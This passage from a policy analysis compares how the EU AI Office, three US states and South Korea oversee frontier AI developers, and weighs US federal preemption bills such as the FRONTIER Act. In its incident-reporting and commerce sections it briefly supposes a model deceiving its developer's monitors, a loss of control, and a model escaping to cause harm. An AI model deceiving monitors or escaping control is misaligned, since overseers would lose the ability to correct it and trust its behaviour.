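Forty people working 220 days a year provide 8,800 working days. Repeating the outside evaluations estimated earlier at 5,760 days would take about two thirds of that time. The staff must also read frameworks and Model Reports, handle incidents, send requests and defend decisions in court, and some of them are presumably lawyers and policy officials who cannot test a model. The AI Office can probably investigate two or three models thoroughly in a year, but for most of the others it has to rely largely on what the developers report.

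The Swiss-founded think tank Pour Demain recommended raising the number of staff who supervise general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030, Lawfare reports. It found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. The target is four times the number now working on AI safety, although the two categories may not match exactly. If the number of very large models grows more than sixfold between 2027 and 2030, as the projections cited earlier suggest, even 160 people would have less time for each model than the present staff have.

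According to the European Commission, the Office also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. It may therefore have to divide the same officials' time, or at least the same budget, between complaints about a chatbot's labelling and evaluations of frontier models.

Hiring is difficult because the large developers pay engineers several times what the EU institutions can offer. The Office partly makes up for this by buying outside expertise. It put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical assistance on AI safety, one part of which, the European Commission says, covers evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. That is little compared with the cost of developing one leading system, but testing a model costs much less than training one, and the Commission can require the provider to give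 it access to the model.

The American state bodies are less prepared for this work. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly prepares for earthquakes, fires and floods, so it knows how to handle urgent reports but has little experience assessing software. SB 53 also created a consortium, which must deliver a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, by 1 January 2027. Steptoe expects the cluster to let the state test models itself. It would help the state test models with published weights, but SB 53 does not require companies to hand over closed models.

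New York's choice of a financial regulator looks better for this purpose. The Department of Financial Services already examines banks and insurers and has enforced detailed cybersecurity rules on them since 2017. Its staff are used to asking companies for evidence, though the department will need people who understand frontier models. Illinois leaves much of the technical work to auditors whom the developers hire. This spares the state from recruiting specialists, but officials will need some expertise to recognise a poor audit.

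In South Korea, the ministry can draw on the national AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 within a state research institute. The ministry also runs a help desk through the Korea Software Industry Association. The help desk is well suited to explaining the rules, but companies may be reluctant to admit violations to an industry association, and officials learn little from the help desk about the strongest foreign models.

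### The information gap

A regulator mostly knows what the developer has chosen to report, while the developer also knows how it trained its model, which tests it ran, which results it left out and what its monitoring staff saw. Hiring more staff would not close this gap, because even an expert cannot see what a selective report leaves out.

Regulators do not have to check everything, however. Suppose a Model Report contains 40 factual claims, two of them false, and officials check ten at random. The chance that they find at least one false claim is

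1 − (30 × 29) / (40 × 39) ≈ 44%

If they check 20, the chance rises to about 76%. Such spot checks, combined with a large fine for misleading information, could give even a small office considerable influence. They require original records, which the Commission can demand. They work only for verifiable claims, such as the number of volunteers in a trial, and cannot reveal a risk the company never mentioned.

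People outside the company's management can help by telling regulators what the company leaves out. Besides its whistleblower tool, the AI Office has a complaints channel for AI systems and another for companies that build on another company's general-purpose model. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that two of the three routes require complainants to give their names. A start-up whose product depends on OpenAI or Google may hesitate to give its name when complaining about its supplier, even though the Commission promises confidentiality.

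The open letter that Uuk summarises proposes checking compute use. This would be particularly useful because a company could otherwise avoid the heaviest duties by hiding a training run. Officials could compare a company's figures with its chip purchases, electricity bills and data centre contracts. These records would reveal a large hidden run, but officials could not use them to tell a run of 9×10^24 operations from one of 1.1×10^25.

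Regulators of more established dangers also station staff on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating commercial nuclear power plant, where they can watch daily work and talk to employees without waiting for a report. A few inspectors inside each large AI developer would probably learn more than a much larger team in Brussels or Sacramento. Developers would worry about leaks, and inspectors who spend years in one company may come to see problems as its managers do. Nuclear regulators rotate their inspectors to guard against this. None of the five regimes expressly provides for resident inspectors, although the European Commission's power to demand employee-level access during an evaluation is a step towards them.

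### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

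That number overstates the size of the safety inquiry. According to Euractiv, it refers to requests about copyright, including requests to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they handle outside safety recommendations. These are good first questions because the Commission can compare the answers across companies and check them against what each company promised in its framework.

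The Commission took a harder tone in September after further incidents with OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly over specific incidents. The Commission has not used that power, and Stanciuc reports that its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic had not gone beyond requests for information by early December.

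California's Attorney General has announced an investigation into the OpenAI breach but has not announced a penalty. New York and Illinois cannot yet enforce the main duties in their laws, and South Korea is still in its grace period.

After only four months, it is too early to call the Commission timid. It opened its case against X in December 2023, about four months after the Digital Services Act's duties began to apply to the largest platforms, and took almost two years to impose a fine. If it opened a case against an AI developer this December and worked at the same speed, the fine would come in late 2028, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. The Commission therefore needs to use its faster powers, above all evaluations and binding commitments, while the model is still in use.

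## Conflicts between state, federal and foreign rules

A developer that releases one model worldwide may have to answer to the European Commission, three US states and South Korea's science ministry. Their rules rarely contradict each other, so the developer can usually comply with them all by following the strictest rule on each point. The more serious conflict is within the United States, where the federal government has tried to displace state AI laws even though it has no frontier AI law to replace them.

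### One release under five regimes

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3×10^26 operations and releases it worldwide in March 2028, when the last of the Illinois duties will apply. Suppose also that South Korea's ministry has decided the model meets its three conditions.

The EU's duties start first, because the company may have to notify the Commission a year before release. The company then writes a safety framework. It can draft the framework to the standard of the Code of Practice, which is the most detailed, add any of the states' ten subjects that the draft doesn't cover, and publish a redacted version for the states. A single testing programme can supply the evidence for every regulator.

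| Document | Where the company can reuse it | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | EU and the three states | The AI Office gets the full text; the states require a public version |
| Test results | All five | The AI Office gets full results with samples, the Korean ministry gets the results of the risk assessment, and the states get summaries |
| System card | The three states | Illinois requires machine-readable summaries |
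| Summary of risks from internal use | The three states | Each state has its own recipient |
| Incident report | EU and the three states | Definitions and deadlines |
| Compliance audit | Illinois | It does not replace the outside model evaluation in the EU's Code |

Incident reports are the hardest to standardise. If thieves copy the model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the Code gives the company five days to tell the AI Office, but none of the three states requires a report for the theft alone. If the model deceives the company's monitors in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk, New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days. A cautious company would probably send every report within 72 hours.

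Reusing the framework also creates a legal risk. California can penalise a company for departing from its published framework, so any detail the company copies into it from the version it gives the EU's AI Office becomes enforceable there. The company's lawyers may therefore prefer to give the AI Office a detailed document and publish a less detailed one. That seems lawful as long as the published document covers the required subjects and misleads nobody. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

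### Accepting another government's rules

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on incident reporting are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. If it breaks that rule, it also breaks California's law. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, though Illinois adds a condition on audits. No federal law requires developers to report these incidents, so the states have no federal rule to accept yet.

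California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. It bars the state's cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so California has accepted the argument for uniform rules, at least within its borders.

None of the five regimes appears to treat compliance with a foreign law as compliance with its own. Mutual recognition would be difficult because the laws set different standards. A Californian court would assess whether a company kept its promises, while the Commission can also judge whether those promises were adequate. Shared technical standards for testing would probably save companies more work than a recognition agreement.

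### Why an executive order cannot displace a state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It comes from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes the Constitution, federal laws and treaties superior to state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly by writing in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts also find preemption where a company cannot obey both laws, where a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one, or where Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left no room for states to add their own rules.

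An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can change the law for everyone else only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills by executive order. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only with authority from Congress, which no agency clearly has for catastrophic risks from AI.

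President Trump's order of December 2025 therefore worked indirectly. It directed the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from the states concerned, and called for a draft federal law. The order could put pressure on California, but SB 53 stayed in force.

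Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* calls Colorado the test case in the resulting dispute. Colorado's 2024 law dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so a ruling on it would not settle whether states may regulate frontier models.

No lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois Act appears to have become public by early December 2026. The closest case concerns AB 2013, another Californian law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued over it in December 2025, and a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that four nonprofits sued five developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in November 2026 to freeze frontier development. That suit does not challenge any of the state laws.

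### The Great American AI Act

Congress could settle the matter with a statute, but it has not agreed on one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. In exchange, large developers would have federal duties similar to those in state laws, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws, including their standards on audits and whistleblowers, and let state attorneys general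 enforce the federal version.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it turned the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling.

American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* asks where to draw the line between developing AI and deploying it, which is unclear in practice. A state law requiring chatbots to stop encouraging self-harm would regulate a use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply. A developer could then argue that the law regulates development and that the federal act therefore blocks it.

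### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier-model part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' thresholds for compute and harm but adds duties that no state imposes.

The bill defines a large frontier developer as one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover many well-funded laboratories that fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold, but not those with no product to sell. Large developers would have to follow a published framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Unlike the states, the federal government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

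Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a licensed "independent verification organization". This organization would report at least every six months on whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that set its biology tier at 50% could therefore fail this review even if it followed its framework perfectly. The company would have to respond to recommended corrections, but the bill does not expressly require it to make them.

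The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or any loss of control of the model, even if nobody was hurt. The breach of Hugging Face would probably have qualified as a loss of control.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. For most other violations, the limit is $1 million a day. A company with $20 billion in revenue that broke one rule for a year could therefore owe $365 million, or about 1.8% of its revenue, which is much closer to the EU's maximum than to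 California's.

In return, the states would lose their power to impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. This ban has no end date. It is narrower than the one in the June draft, but the wording creates several problems:

- A state could argue that its existing law is not "new". The bill also says that states may not "enforce" such rules, which suggests that it covers existing laws, but a court would have to decide.
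- The ban on state rules has no delayed start, so it would normally apply on the day the bill became law. The federal duties on frameworks and audits would start up to a year later. In between, a company might have to follow neither set of rules.
- The bill's rules on false statements cover certain documents that it requires, such as the reports that developers publish with their models. California's prohibition also covers interviews and blog posts.
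- Officials could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, even if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous.

Read literally, the ban would also not cover some of the strictest state rules. New York's original prohibition on unreasonably risky releases did not require disclosures, audits or incident reports. A state could perhaps revive it, although developers would argue that it obstructed the federal scheme. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since the bill covers disclosures by developers, not by their employees.

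### Which bills are still alive

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different approach, a bill that would override state AI laws. It would impose a "duty of care" on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain releases, subject to a challenge in court. The negotiators had not published a text, and Stan relies on a Reuters report sourced to aides and others close to the talks, so the terms may have changed.

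| Proposal | Main federal duties | Effect on state laws | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Frameworks and audits | Blocks laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | The same, plus licensed verifiers and emergency orders | Blocks new duties on disclosure, audits and incidents, with no end date | Introduced in the House |
| Senate draft | Duty of care; power to block releases | Overrides state AI laws | No text published by mid-September |

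Members of Congress have also proposed narrower measures. One bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

All pending bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act will almost certainly have to be reintroduced. Its prospects changed in November, when Democrats won both chambers. Rijo (2026) writes in *Democrats win Congress* that the result upended Republican plans to preempt state laws. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act to pass early in 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption.

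President Trump would still have to sign the bill. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that the threat of a veto favours light regulation. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats had won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 34 House Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier, but this is a guess about how he would react to an election defeat.

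### The case for a single federal rule

Supporters of preemption argue first that complying with many state laws is costly. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the act, contrasts its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork". The patchwork currently consists of three very similar laws, and the company in the example could reuse most of its documents. The cost argument therefore rests mainly on a forecast that more states will legislate and their laws will diverge. This is plausible, since Illinois has already added audits and New York's regulator can add reporting rules. If 20 states each required a separate $2 million audit, the $40 million total would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 8%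 for one with $500 million.

Their strongest premise is that the federal government knows more about national security. To judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons goes beyond public knowledge, an evaluator may need classified information, which a state emergency office does not have. The federal government already runs voluntary tests of models through the former AI Safety Institute, which WilmerHale says has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask whether leadership and staffing changes have weakened the center. But federal testing could operate alongside state reporting, so this premise supports a federal role more than it supports removing the states' role.

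The remaining premise is that the market for AI models is national. A company will not train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state can set the rule for everyone, including people in Ohio who cannot vote in California. This is a fair democratic objection, which Congress can address at any time by passing a law.

Together, these premises make a good case for a federal statute, but they do not justify blocking the state laws before the federal duties take effect.

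### The case for keeping the state laws

Defenders of the state laws point out that there is no federal rule to replace them. Roll Call reports that the executive order Trump signed in early June 2026 set up only voluntary reviews of new frontier models. If the federal government blocked the state laws today, American developers would have no binding duties in the United States specific to frontier models. This argument would be much weaker if Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act, which is stricter than the state laws in several ways.

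Defenders add that the three laws largely match, so they impose little extra cost. That is true now, but it will stay true only if the states keep copying one another.

They also say that states produce evidence for Congress to use. The FRONTIER Act supports this, because its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's and its compliance audit closely resembles Illinois's. Its broader definition of an incident also corrects a weakness that the OpenAI breach exposed in California's law. So far, however, the states have mostly given Congress wording, with little evidence of whether these duties reduce risk, because California keeps its incident reports confidential and no state has imposed a penalty.

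A sensible compromise would let federal law replace a matching state duty only once the federal duty has taken effect and is being enforced. Companies would eventually have a single rule to follow, with no gap during which none applied. States could still legislate on subjects that Congress had not addressed.

### Interstate commerce

Opponents can also challenge the state laws under the Constitution, even if Congress passes no new statute. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively. A developer could argue that California is regulating how a company in Texas trains a model for customers across the country.

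The states have a good reply in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork sold there. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, holding that a state law is not invalid merely because it affects business practices elsewhere. SB 53 also treats Californian and other developers alike, and writing the documents it requires seems less burdensome than rebuilding barns to comply with the pork law.

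The objection would be stronger if a company trained and used a model entirely outside California and never offered it there. California would then have only a weak connection to the model, even if the model could escape and cause harm in the state.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects companies from censorship and from some requirements to speak. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, courts are more willing to uphold a rule that makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its products. A developer could object that information about the danger its model poses is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, since experts' estimates of that danger differ by a factor of thousands.

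It could also cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The state would answer that those reports forced companies to take positions on political controversies, while SB 53 requires a developer to describe its own safety practices and lets it choose those practices.

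The states would probably win a court challenge to their incident-reporting rules, because the reports mostly contain dates and events and go to officials. Rules that require companies to publish assessments of catastrophic risk are more vulnerable because those assessments require judgment. Losing those rules would weaken the states' system more than a similar ruling would weaken the EU's, since the states rely so heavily on publication.

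### Amodei's proposal and "regulatory capture"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stricter rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His legislation would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training runs, a power that none of the three state laws grants. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in development.

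Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry has gained so much influence over its regulation that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. The suspicion here is that large developers want rules that they can afford to follow but new competitors cannot.

Duties with a fixed cost can favor large developers. If assessments and audits cost $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, while one with $500 million would spend 2%. An established developer may also have more influence over what counts as an acceptable test.

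It fits the rest of the plan less well. A power to block training would mostly affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and a waiting period would give their rivals time to catch up. Congress could reduce the remaining danger by applying the most expensive duties only to the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act does, and by keeping evaluators financially independent of the companies they inspect. Anthropic may well benefit from some of these rules, but they could still protect the public.
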